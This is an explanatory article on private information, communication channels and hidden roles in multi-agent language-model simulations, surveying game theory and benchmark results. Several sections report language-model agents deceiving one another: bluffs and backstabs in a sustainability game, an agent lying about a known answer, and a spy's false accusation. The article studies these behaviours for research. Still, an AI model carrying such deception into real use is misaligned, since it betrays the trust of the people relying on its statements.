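# Private information and communication channels in multi-agent language-model simulations

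## What an agent in a simulation can see

In a multi-agent language-model simulation, several language models play a game, trade in a market or work on a shared task, mostly by writing messages to one another. Researchers use these simulations to study whether models cooperate, bargain, deceive or collude. The results depend heavily on what information each model can see. One player may hold a secret role, two traders may exchange messages that nobody else can read, and a conversation may become too long to fit in the prompt, so that a model can no longer see the earliest messages.

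An agent is a language model that the program calls repeatedly with a prompt, and whose output counts as a message or a move. The environment is the rest of the program. It holds the true state of the game, applies the rules and selects what goes into each agent's prompt. A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has only the information in the prompt and whatever the model learned in training. Every restriction on information is therefore a choice about the text of the prompt.

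### The simulation loop

In a small example game with three agents, A, B and C, the environment secretly makes one agent the spy (here A) and the other two loyal. All three prompts state that there is exactly one spy. The agents exchange messages, then simultaneously each accu ​ses one other agent or abstains. An agent that receives two accusations is eliminated. Each loyal agent scores 1 point if the spy is eliminated, and the spy scores 1 point if a loyal agent is eliminated. An agent loses 2 points if it makes an accusation that no other agent joins.

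The environment runs this game as a loop. It looks up whose turn it is and writes a prompt containing the rules, that agent's role and the messages the agent may read. The model returns text. The environment extracts a message or a move from the text, checks that the rules allow it, updates the stored state and goes on to the next agent.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for nine agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team. Only the game engine stores the roles. Before each decision, a "context builder" assembles the public history, the private events visible to that player, the list of living players, and the types of action available. When an agent's output makes no sense or breaks the rules, a fallback picks a safe legal move if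 it can, and the game continues.

Gao and colleagues enforce the separation in code. The context becomes plain text before it reaches the model, so the agent cannot access the hidden roles. A weaker design would put the full state into every prompt and instruct each model to ignore what its character should not know. A correct accusation would then be no evidence of reasoning, because the model could have read the answer in its prompt. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) also keeps each agent's information separate. Its 18 agents choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds, and each decision is a separate model call that contains only that agent's information.

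In Concordia, a simulation library from Google DeepMind, a "game master" serves as the environment, and a language model can do part of its work. The designer can choose how far hard-coded rules constrain the game master (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*). *Doing Things with Words* (2025) explains that all actions and observations in Concordia are English strings, so a loosely constrained game master could include a secret in the wrong agent's observation. Concordia also offers several orders of play, which affect what each agent sees. The last agent to speak in a sequence has read what all the others said, while agents acting simultaneously can't see each other's current moves.

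### Factored-observation stochastic games

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, give a mathematical model that fits this loop closely, the factored-observation stochastic game. Play starts in an initial world state. In each state w the active players choose actions, which together form the joint action a, and any player who is not active contributes a blank. The transition function T(w, a) gives a probability for each possible next state, and the game moves to a state w′ drawn from those probabilities. The reward function R(w, a) assigns every player a number, which the player need not see. Then the observation function produces what the players do see:

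O(w, a, w′) = (O_priv(1), …, O_priv(N), O_pub)

Player i receives a private observation, O_priv(i), and a public observation, O_pub, and can tell which is which. "Factored" refers to this split into one public part and a private part for each player.

| Element of the model | Part of a language-model simulation |
|---|---|
| Players | The agents |
| World state w | The environment's record: roles, messages so far, who is still in |
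| Joint action a | The messages and moves from the agents called this turn |
| Transition function T | The rules, with any random draws |
| Reward function R | The scoring |
| Public observation O_pub | Text that goes to every agent, marked as public |
| Private observation O_priv(i) | Text that goes only to agent i |
| Information state of player i | Everything agent i has received and done so far |

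The last row matters most for what follows. A player's information state, or local view, is the sequence of its own observations and its own actions in order. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, write it as

s_i = (O_i⁰, a_i⁰, O_i¹, a_i¹, …, O_iᵗ)

and define a policy as a rule that turns each information state into probabilities over the legal actions. For a language model, the sequence can literally be the prompt. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encodes the video game Among Us in this way: each observation is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), each action is a single token, and the model picks its move by predicting the next token of its own history.

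If two different courses of the game leave B with the same information state, B's policy must give each action the same probability in both. For example, if C were the spy and A loyal, but B received exactly the same text, B's behaviour could not depend on which of them was the spy, however capable the model.

An older model, the partially observable stochastic game, gives each player an observation without marking any part of it as public. Kovařík and colleagues show that removing these marks leaves a strategically equivalent game, with the same information, choices and outcomes. But an agent cannot tell from its own prompt whether a line also appears in other agents' prompts, unless something marks the line as public.

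### Who sees what in the three-agent game

In a two-message run of the spy game, B first broadcasts "I am loyal." A then writes to C alone, "B is the spy. Accuse B with me."

| | Environment | A (spy) | B (loyal) | C (loyal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one spy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A is the spy | yes | yes | no | no |
| B is loyal | yes | yes, by elimination | yes | no |
| C is loyal | yes | yes, by elimination | no | yes |
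| B's public message | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A's private message to C | yes | yes | no | yes |

B can narrow the spy down to A or C, and C can narrow it down to A or B. B can't see A's message, but A and C both have it, and each knows that the other does. Kovařík and colleagues handle this case by letting an observation belong to any subset of the players and labeling it with that subset.

Each of the usual restrictions on information changes an entry in this table or adds a row, without changing the voting rule or the scores. For example, if the environment privately shows C the line "B is loyal", C can deduce that A is the spy and that A's message, which might otherwise have been a genuine warning, is a lie.

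A hidden role is a private fact that also determines its holder's goals. The scoring already takes the roles into account, so printing them in every prompt would not change how rewards are calculated, but agents would no longer have to guess each other's roles. *EpiAgent* (2026), a method for training agents through self-play, separates each agent's fixed private information from the part of the state that changes as the agents interact. A role that lasts the whole game is part of the fixed information.

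Channels and topology determine where messages go. A channel is a rule about who may send a message, who can read it, and who can see that it was sent. When A writes to C, the environment could also deliver the message to B, or tell B only that A wrote to C, which would make B suspicious without revealing what A said. Topology is the network of who can hear whom. If the link from B to C is removed, C never receives B's denial and decides on A's word alone. In *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, an agent observes a local part of the environment's state and the messages addressed to it in the last round. Some environments also forbid an agent to write to certain recipients. Strictly speaking, this changes the sender's legal actions, but the recipient sees the same thing as if the message had been lost.

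Memory limits don't change the observation function, but they keep part of the agent's full history out of its prompt. If C's prompt has room for only one message, C reads the accusation but no longer has B's denial. Kovařík and colleagues treat imperfect recall as a property of a particular agent and leave the underlying game unchanged.

### Common knowledge

Agents can act differently when everyone has heard a message than when everyone also knows that everyone heard it. Suppose the environment privately shows B, and then C, a message saying that A is the spy. Both loyal agents now know who the spy is, but B has to decide whether to accuse A without knowing that C also knows.

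B scores 1 if C joins the accusation and loses 2 if C does not. If p is the probability that C joins, accusing has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 2/3. But B has no sign that C received the line. If B thinks there is a one-half chance that C received it, and expects C to abstain otherwise, then p is at most 1/2 and the expected score from accusing is at most −1/2. B therefore abstains, C does the same for the same reason, and the spy survives even though every loyal agent knows who it is.

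If the environment instead announces the same line to all three agents and marks it as public, B knows that C has it, C knows that B knows this, and so on without end. Accusing A together is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither B nor C gains by backing out alone. Abstaining together is also an equilibrium, so the announcement makes the joint accusation possible but doesn't guarantee it. One extra private note telling B that C has the line would not be enough, because B still wouldn't know whether C knows that B has it, and C would abstain otherwise.

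*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the standard definitions. A group has E-knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, E²-knowledge when everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge when this holds at every level. The paper's example is the muddy children puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both can already see, and repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. At first both answer no. Alice can infer from Bob's "no" that he sees mud, because otherwise he would have known at once that he was the muddy one. The mud he sees must be hers, so she answers yes the second time, and so does Bob, by the same reasoning. If the father had instead told each child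 privately that at least one was muddy, neither would ever have found out.

Kovařík and colleagues count information as public when each agent received it in a way that makes it obviously common knowledge, for example through speech in front of the whole group or a card placed face up. Other common knowledge can be hard to work out, because it requires reasoning about the other agents' reasoning.

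These definitions describe ideal reasoners. Halpern and Moses require an agent's knowledge to depend only on its own history. For a language model, this limits what the model could work out, but the model may not work it out. *EpiAgent* covers only each agent's beliefs about the others' private information and leaves beliefs about beliefs to future work. When a group of language models fails to coordinate after an announcement, the cause may be the prompts or the models' failure to draw the inference.

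### One shared history

Many multi-agent programs have no private messages. In the group chat of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building such programs, each agent has its own session, but an orchestrator sends every reply to all the other agents before the next turn. In the sample code in Microsoft's *Group Chat*, from an earlier toolkit, each agent keeps its own list and appends every group message to it, so the separate lists amount to one shared history.

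If the spy game is run this way, the last row of the table changes. A still writes "To C only: B is the spy. Accuse B with me," but "To C only" is now just text in the transcript, and B's next prompt includes the whole message. B can deny the charge before the vote. B also learns that A has asserted as fact a claim that B knows to be false. This is evidence against A but not proof, because a loyal agent might also have stated a bold guess as fact. If A's prompt specifies that every agent reads every message, A has good reason not to send this one.

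Halpern and Moses describe the limiting case, in which processors share one memory and all their knowledge rests on its contents. Whatever any of them knows is then common knowledge. Language-model agents with a shared history can differ from this case in two ways. First, they may have private instructions. In Microsoft's sample code, the writer and the editor each have one at the start of their message lists, and the program never publishes it. A secret role placed there would stay secret even if the agents shared a history, though private messages would not. Second, the agents may not know that the history is shared. If A's instructions still promise that a message marked "to C only" will stay private, all three agents have read A's message, but it is not common knowledge because A has no way to know that B has read it.

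### Werewolf, Avalon and Diplomacy

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few werewolves who know one another play against a larger group of villagers who know only their own roles. At night the werewolves choose a victim and some villagers use secret powers. The seer, for example, learns whether one chosen player is a werewolf. By day the survivors talk openly and vote to remove a suspect. The village wins by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once they equal the others in number. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses seven players, with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor who can protect one player each night, and three plain villagers. The nine-player version by Gao and colleagues has three werewolves and replaces the doctor with a witch and a hunter.

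Avalon, a version of The Resistance for five to ten players, also hides an evil minority among a good majority, but nobody leaves the game. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If it is approved, the team members secretly play success or failure, and a single failure usually makes the quest fail. The good side needs three successful quests. One good player, Merlin, knows who most or all of the evil players are but must hint at this discreetly, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

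In the game Diplomacy, the board is public and there are no hidden roles, but the players' deals and intended moves are not public. Seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War. Before each round of moves, they negotiate, largely in private pairs, and then write secret orders that take effect all at once. Attacks usually need support from other units, often another player's, but players don't have to keep their promises.

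## Private observations: facts that only some agents hold

Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent are checking a delivery of electrical connectors. The buyer's agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the supplier's agent knows which type was sent. Neither alone can tell whether the delivery is right. This is a pooling problem because both agents want the answer and can get it if each states the type it knows. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses this example to show that the content of the message matters. If the two types are equally likely, each agent's honest estimate that the delivery is right is 50%, whatever it has seen, so exchanging estimates doesn't help them find the answer.

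Suppose the supplier's agent also knows, in confidence, that a rival of the buyer received the wrong type in the same shipment. The agent should tell the buyer which type it sent and not mention the rival. Saying nothing would protect the secret but leave the buyer without an answer. Even a refusal can leak information, since "I can't discuss the other customer's order" reveals that another customer has an order.

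If the delivery turns out to be wrong, the agents may bargain over compensation. The supplier's agent can pay up to $40, and the buyer's agent can accept $25 or more. Any sum in that range would suit both, but neither knows the other's limit, and each has reason to hide its own. A buyer's agent that admits it would take $25 will probably get only $25. Each agent therefore has to infer the other's limit from offers that may be exaggerated. If both hold out too long, they may break off talks even though a deal was available.

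### One author or separate agents

Many early simulations avoided all three problems by letting a single model write the whole conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much this changes the results. They used SOTOPIA, a simulation framework in which two characters with private goals talk and act. They ran 450 simulations per model and setting, covering 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters in each, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B.

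In "Script" mode, one model receives both characters' goals and secrets and writes the entire exchange. In "Agents" mode, each character is a separate agent that receives only its own goals and secrets. "Mindreaders" mode keeps the separate agents but also gives each one the other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 rated how fully the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

Script and Mindreaders both scored significantly higher than Agents. In a cooperative task where two strangers at a party compare lists of friends to find one in common, Mindreaders did about as well as Script, so the missing information explains most of the gap between Script and Agents on this task. In a bargaining task, Mindreaders scored significantly below Script. Seeing the other side's goal was not enough when each agent still had to argue for its own side, a conflict that a single author writing both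 sides can avoid. Script conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, and Agents conversations 30%. A high sale rate is weak evidence of bargaining skill, though, because a seller can also reach it by always giving in.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 Script conversations and put it back in Agents mode. Human judges found its dialogue as natural as the scripts. Its sales rate jumped to 93%, which they attribute to an agreeable style rather than better negotiation. It barely improved on the mutual-friend task. The model that writes a script sees both friend lists, so it can name the right friend early, on average 13% of the way through the conversation, against 39% for separate agents. The fine-tuned agents learned to suggest a name early, but each still saw only its own list and so lacked the information that made the suggestions in the scripts correct.

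Later work with stronger models finds smaller but persistent difficulties. *Social World Models* (2025), for example, addresses the inference problem by giving an agent a prediction of the other agent's state before it acts. The paper reports that this helped most pairings of o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 on the harder SOTOPIA scenarios, though some pairings did no better or got worse.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests confidentiality in 160 workplace scenarios for three to five agents, with sharing rules that depend on the channel. In one scenario, a personnel agent has to plan layoffs with a manager and a finance agent without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. The overall score is the geometric mean of four measures: sharing the right facts, asking the right agent, speed, and keeping secrets. An agent that keeps its secrets by saying nothing scores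 close to zero as a result. GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, with 0.62 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.15 with a plain prompt and 0.40 with a prompt designed to make it track the other agents' beliefs. The second prompt also cut its rate of serious leaks from 9.9% to 2.7%.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task, the standard test of how well a group pools its members' information. The facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the best option only by combining the facts that individual members hold.

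For example, four agents choose between suppliers X and Y by counting merits. All four know Y's three merits, but each knows only one of X's four merits, and no two know the same one. Before they share what they know, each agent counts three merits for Y and one for X, so all four would vote for Y. If they share all the facts, X wins by four to three.

Discussion corrects the mistake only if it brings out most of the private facts. After two agents have stated theirs, those two count two merits for X, and the other two count three, which ties X with Y. No agent counts four until a third agent states its private fact. Private facts are also less likely to come up than shared ones. If each agent mentions one of its four facts at random, a given merit of Y comes up with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, because any of the four agents could mention it. A given merit of X comes up with probability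 25%, and all four come up in the same round with probability 1/256. Because the first vote was unanimous, the agents also have no reason to suspect that they are missing anything.

Human groups also have trouble pooling facts that only some members hold. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups discussed shared facts much more than unique ones, and solved hidden profiles far less often than groups with complete information.

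Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks in which only some agents know certain facts. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that the water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone seems harmless, but together they rule out the bridge. The prompts don't mention that the agents have different information.

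Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 groups | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it solved when given all the facts and failed when given only some of them. This filter guarantees that GPT-4.1, at least, scores low before discussion and high with full information. It does not directly select for tasks that agents fail after discussion.

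The agents mostly failed to state their private facts. When the environment added everything an agent knew to its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Asking the agents to share was less effective. On the three-task set, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A short protocol worked better, bringing GPT-4.1 to 80% on the 18 tasks without any hint that the agents' information differed. Each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and voted only after two such rounds.

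One weakness of HiddenBench is that the private facts are always the useful ones, so a group could do well by trusting whatever only one agent has said. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B only part of the evidence. It chose correctly 91% of the time with just the private facts and 6% with just the shared facts. In their own benchmark, the facts stay the same but their distribution among agents varies, so private facts sometimes favour the wrong option. Preferring rare facts then worked no better on average than choosing facts at random.

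Imel and colleagues also found that the deciding model gave extra weight to a fact labelled as known to several agents. The label added no evidence, because those agents had all received the same sentence from the environment. In the classic hidden-profile arrangement, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

### Sending conclusions, and passing on news

Agents can also lose private information by exchanging recommendations instead of facts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which Alice and Bob choose between actions 1 and 0 based on a series of coin flips split between them. In one case, Alice's first flip gives action 1 a 70% chance of being right. Bob's flip lowers this to 55%. Alice's second flip lowers it to 45%, but she can interpret that flip only if she knows Bob's.

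If Alice and Bob send only their preferred actions, both recommend 1, although Bob's recommendation is based on a probability of 55%. Alice learns nothing about Bob's flip and stays with 1, which is now the worse choice. If they send probabilities, Alice can infer Bob's flip from his 55%, and she switches to 0. With these numbers, exchanging recommendations leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time.

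Language models do not get this benefit automatically. In a maze task, the probabilities that models wrote out were often no better than bare recommendations until Shi and colleagues corrected them to match how often the models were right. Even perfect probabilities can be useless when the facts matter only in combination, as with the connectors. In Chu and Shen's version, which had several product specifications to match, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave the right answer in all 60.

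*Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a single piece of news spreads among agents that have no joint decision to make. Five GPT-4o mini agents exchanged messages for ten rounds and could also invent new agents to contact. The environment gave the news to all five at once, to only one agent, or to one more agent each round. Zhang and colleagues recorded the shares of agents that knew the news and that had passed it on.

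A smaller share of agents passed the news on when they received it one at a time than when all five received it at once. Agents were especially unlikely to pass on gossip about outsiders. But a message counted as carrying the news only if a sentence-comparison model rated it more than 80% similar to the original, so the figures may exclude loose paraphrases.

### Switching information on and off in a sustainability game

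The experiments so far mostly compare split information with complete information. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, instead added particular items to the agents' prompts. In their game, 20 agents running on gpt-5-mini build industry and armies and can attack their neighbours in a network. Polluting industry and armies use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses. The prompts also falsely present green production to all the agents as a way to restore the biosphere.

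In some runs, agents declare whom they will attack next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues count a declaration as a lie if the agent's next action does not match it. The lie is a bluff if the agent announces an attack but attacks no one, a diversion if it attacks an agent other than the one it named, and a backstab if it promises peace and then attacks. Reputation memory shows each agent how often its neighbours' past declarations matched their actions.

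| Added to the prompts | Biosphere left at the end | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' resources | 3.5% → 22.6% | Attacks almost triple; 55% of agents survive either way |
| Declarations | 26.2% → 42.3% | Runs ending in extinction fall from 40% to 7%; surviving agents fall from 65% to 35% |
| Permission to lie | 40% → 46% (54% → 61% with reputation memory) | Lies rise from 44% to 65% of declarations |
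| Reputation memory | 40% → 54% (46% → 61% with permission to lie) | Extinction falls from 13% of runs to none; the lie rate hardly changes |
| Size of the biosphere, when it starts large | 73% → 57% | The lie rate stays between 65% and 70% |

Agents rarely attacked when they could not see their neighbours' armies. More information did not make them more peaceful, since an agent that can see those armies can pick a weak target. A fuller biosphere is not clear evidence of restraint, because battles destroy armies that would otherwise use it up, and fewer agents survived to draw on it when declarations were on.

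The 44% lie rate without permission probably overstates deception. Agents see their neighbours' new resources before they act, so an agent that honestly changes its plan also counts as a liar. Backstabs, the lies hardest to explain as honest changes of plan, made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

Some of the comparisons also rest on few runs. The test of neighbours' resources used one run for each combination of settings, 96 in all, and the test of the biosphere's size used five runs per condition. According to the abstract, knowing the size of the biosphere reduces its depletion, but in the detailed results this knowledge increased depletion when the biosphere started large, as agents that could see that plenty was left used more of it.

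### Weak models or missing information?

One objection is that these failures merely reflect weak models. If so, the gap between a group with split information and a single agent with all of it should close as models improve. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on 12 models, and the gap grew:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | DeepSeek-v4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Group, after taking turns to speak | 18.5% | 43.1% |
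| Full information, no discussion | 35.9% | 95.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 17.4 | 52.3 |

The stronger model was better at both collecting information and using it once complete, but its advantage was much larger in using it. Babu and colleagues then added a controller that asks quiet agents for new facts and challenges early agreement, without supplying evidence or answers. DeepSeek-v4-Pro groups scored 100% with the rule-based version of this controller. The model could already reason from the full set of facts, and changing how the conversation was run was enough to get the agents to share them.

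Asking for missing facts is a skill, and models differ in it. In Li and colleagues' tests of 15 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro groups did best, at 67.1%. These agents often noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than it did with full information.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models solve mazes alone and in pairs. A single agent received two half-maps, while in the paired version two copies of the same model received one half-map each. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs, but larger models and those that reason before answering tended to do better. For example, o3 began by setting a coordinate system and asking its partner for the missing cells, while the weaker gpt-4.1-mini explained its map symbols but didn't propose a way to name positions.

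Agents can also have difficulty using facts after receiving them. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which splits data among agents, found that they worked out suitable communication patterns but failed to combine the data correctly, and that groups did worse with more agents and harder tasks. Extra computation can fix some failures of this kind. When Chu and Shen sent a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 with a larger reasoning allowance.

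If the agents that hold a fact don't share it, the others cannot recover it by reasoning. Han split 16 clue cards among groups of 8-billion-parameter models that had to pick one of 12 answers. The groups were right 26% of the time when the shared record contained 36% of the decisive clues on average, and always right when it contained all of them.

Newer models can pool facts fairly well when they can tell that their own evidence is incomplete. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, though these were not the strongest models available by late 2026. Five agents each saw part of a story in which characters move an object, and had to agree on where it ended up. Before they communicated, more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown", whereas agents in a hidden-profile task start out with a plausible wrong answer. After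 discussion, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs, but in only 14.2% when one agent that knew the answer lied about it. Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when one lied.

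## Hidden roles: secret teams and who knows them

In a hidden-role game, players are secretly divided into two teams. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition. The game begins with a random team assignment, drawn from a known probability distribution. Each player privately learns its own team, and the members of one team also learn everyone else's. All members of a team receive the same payoff, and whatever one team gains, the other loses.

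The informed team is usually a minority, such as the werewolves in Werewolf. If two of five agents are chosen at random as adversaries, there are ten possible pairs. A good agent can rule out the four that include itself, which leaves six equally likely pairs, while each adversary knows the actual pair. In a language-model simulation, one line in each adversary's prompt naming its partner can be enough to create this difference.

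The three-agent spy game fits the definition, except that its penalty for a lone accusation applies to only one of the two loyal agents.

### Teams and roles

Carminati and colleagues distinguish a player's team from its role. The team fixes the player's goal. The role can add private knowledge or special powers, so two players on the same team may know very different things. Avalon has several optional roles of this kind:

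| Role | Team | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good player | Good | Only its own team |
| Merlin | Good | The evil players, except Mordred |
| Percival | Good | Which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which |
| Morgana | Evil | Its evil partner; looks like a possible Merlin to Percival |
| Mordred | Evil | Its evil partner; stays hidden from Merlin |

A win rate for the whole good team combines Merlin's play with that of ordinary good agents. When Merlin votes against a quest team that includes an evil player, the agent may only be acting on a name from its prompt. An ordinary good agent that casts the same vote must have inferred something or guessed.

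### Hidden-role equilibrium

Good players don't know whom to cooperate with, and the adversaries can imitate anything a good player would do. To define the best possible play under these conditions, Carminati and colleagues turn the game into a contest between two known teams:

1. They split every player into a good self and a bad self. B's good self acts if chance puts B on the good team, and B's bad self acts otherwise. The other players see only that B spoke or moved, so they can't tell which self they are dealing with.
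2. All the good selves form one team and all the bad selves form the other. Nobody's team is secret any more, but it is still secret which selves are in play.
3. The good team commits to a strategy for all its members. The strategy covers how long they talk, what they say and how they respond to every possible message.
4. The adversaries learn this strategy and choose the joint reply that hurts the good team most.
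5. The good team's average payoff against that reply is the value of its strategy. A hidden-role equilibrium is a strategy with the highest value.

The adversaries know the good team's strategy but not its private observations or the outcome of its random choices. For example, if the strategy is to pick a quest team at random, the adversaries know that but don't know who will be picked.

The definition leaves the analyst to decide how well the adversaries coordinate. If a single attacker controls several hacked computers, it makes sense to treat them as one player who sees everything they see. But players around a table are separate people who may have different information. Carminati and colleagues show that both assumptions give the same value in Avalon with five or six players.

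Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, is too weak for this purpose because it only rules out outcomes that one player could improve on by changing strategy alone. In the spy game, it is still an equilibrium for B and C to both abstain after the public announcement, even though both would do better if they accused A together. Hidden-role equilibrium accounts for such joint changes because it is based on the best strategy for the whole good team.

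### The price of hidden roles

How much can secrecy cost the good team? Carminati and colleagues define the price of hidden roles as the good team's value when the teams are public divided by its value when they are hidden. They consider games that the good team would always win if the teams were public, and in which the good team is always a majority. Across all such games, the highest price is 1/p, where p is the probability of the likeliest team assignment. (One displayed formula in the paper gives p instead, but the proof and the corollary both give 1/p.)

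The price can't be higher than this, because the good players can always agree to play as if the most likely assignment were true and public. With probability p they are right and win, and otherwise the worst they can do is lose.

Carminati and colleagues construct a game in which the price of hidden roles is this high. All players simultaneously name the full team assignment, and the good team wins only if every good player names it correctly. The adversaries can hide their roles by behaving like good players, so the good team can do no better than agree on one assignment to guess, which is correct with probability p.

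With five players and two adversaries drawn at random, p is 1/10 and the price is at most 10. With nine players and three adversaries, as in the larger Werewolf game described earlier, it is at most 84. In most games the price is lower than this worst case. It also falls if the program draws some teams more often than others. For example, if the first two agents on the program's list are the adversaries in half of all games, good agents that know this can win at least half the time by assuming those two are the adversaries. Agents could learn such a pattern from training or from memories of earlier games, so the program should shuffle the seats.

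### Private knowledge in Avalon

Carminati and colleagues calculated exact values for Avalon, assuming that every pair of players can exchange private messages. The other players see who writes to whom but can't read the messages. When the adversaries are a minority, cryptographic methods let the players imitate a trusted mediator. Each player secretly reports what it knows to the mediator, which then tells each player what to do. Good players report honestly and obey, while adversaries can lie and disobey.

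The results for five players, two of them evil, are:

| Special roles | Good team completes three quests | Evil team then identifies Merlin | Good team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | – | 0.300 |
| Merlin | 100% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 66.9% | 38.7% | 0.410 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 90.5% | 38.3% | 0.558 |

The first two values are simple to derive. Five-player Avalon has two quests that take two players each and three that take three. The evil team loses nothing by letting both small quests succeed, so the good team needs to succeed in only one of the three larger ones. Without special roles, nobody on the good team knows which of the ten possible trios is entirely good. The good team can try three of them, so it wins with probability 3/10. It would always win if the teams were public, so the price of hidden roles here is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.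 This is well below the worst case of 10 because the rules allow three guesses.

Merlin can secretly report the trio of good players. Both evil players can also pose as Merlin and report false trios, but there are then at most three candidate trios for three quests, so one of the quests must succeed. The evil team then has to guess which of the three good players is Merlin. It guesses correctly a third of the time, so the good team wins two thirds of the time.

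Adding Mordred removes one name from Merlin's private information, and the good team's chance of winning falls from 0.667 to 0.410. Also adding Percival and Morgana raises it to 0.558. Almost all of this recovery comes from completing more quests, since the evil team identifies Merlin about as often as before. The number of players, the quests and the voting rules are the same in every row, so a designer can make the game easier or harder for the good team by changing what players privately know.

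With only public messages, the good team can guarantee at most the values in the table, because a team with private channels could always ignore them. The values also assume that both sides play optimally, so they are not direct baselines for benchmarks in which language models chat in public. In those benchmarks, the good team may win more often than these values if its opponents play badly, and less often if it plays badly itself. Carminati and colleagues expect most of the optimal strategies to be inscrutable to humans. They leave open whether the value of a game with only public communication can be computed in finite time.

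### A detective in Mafia

The seer in Werewolf is another good player with private knowledge. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) worked out in *Mafia* how much such a player, whom they call a detective, helps the good side in large games. In their version, M of the R residents are mafia members, and in each round the residents vote before the mafia secretly kills someone.

Without a detective, the citizens' best strategy is to eliminate a resident at random, because mafia members can act exactly like citizens until they have a majority. To pick the victim, all residents are supposed to announce a random number at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of residents determines who is eliminated. The mafia can't steer the result, because it is random as long as at least one resident chooses a number at random.

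Under this strategy, the quantity M(M − 1)/R stays the same on average from one round to the next. Each round removes two residents, and the vote hits a mafia member with probability M/R. The expected value after one round is therefore

(M/R) · (M − 1)(M − 2)/(R − 2) + ((R − M)/R) · M(M − 1)/(R − 2) = M(M − 1)/R

The citizens will probably eliminate the whole mafia if this quantity starts far below 1, while the mafia will probably gain a majority if it starts far above 1. The two sides have comparable chances when M is of the order of √R. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the mafia won half the time with about 0.64√R members, or 64 among 10,000 residents.

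With a single detective, the mafia has a comparable chance of winning only if it makes up a fixed fraction of the population. A detective who only exposed mafia members would not have this effect, because the detective would typically find no more than about half of them before dying, and in a large game the other half could still be far more than √R.

The names of confirmed citizens are more useful. In the strategy that Braverman and colleagues analyse, the detective checks residents at random, compiles a list of citizens and sends it privately to everyone on it. The detective then asks to be voted out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The listed citizens now know one another, as the mafia members do, and can decide the votes as a group.

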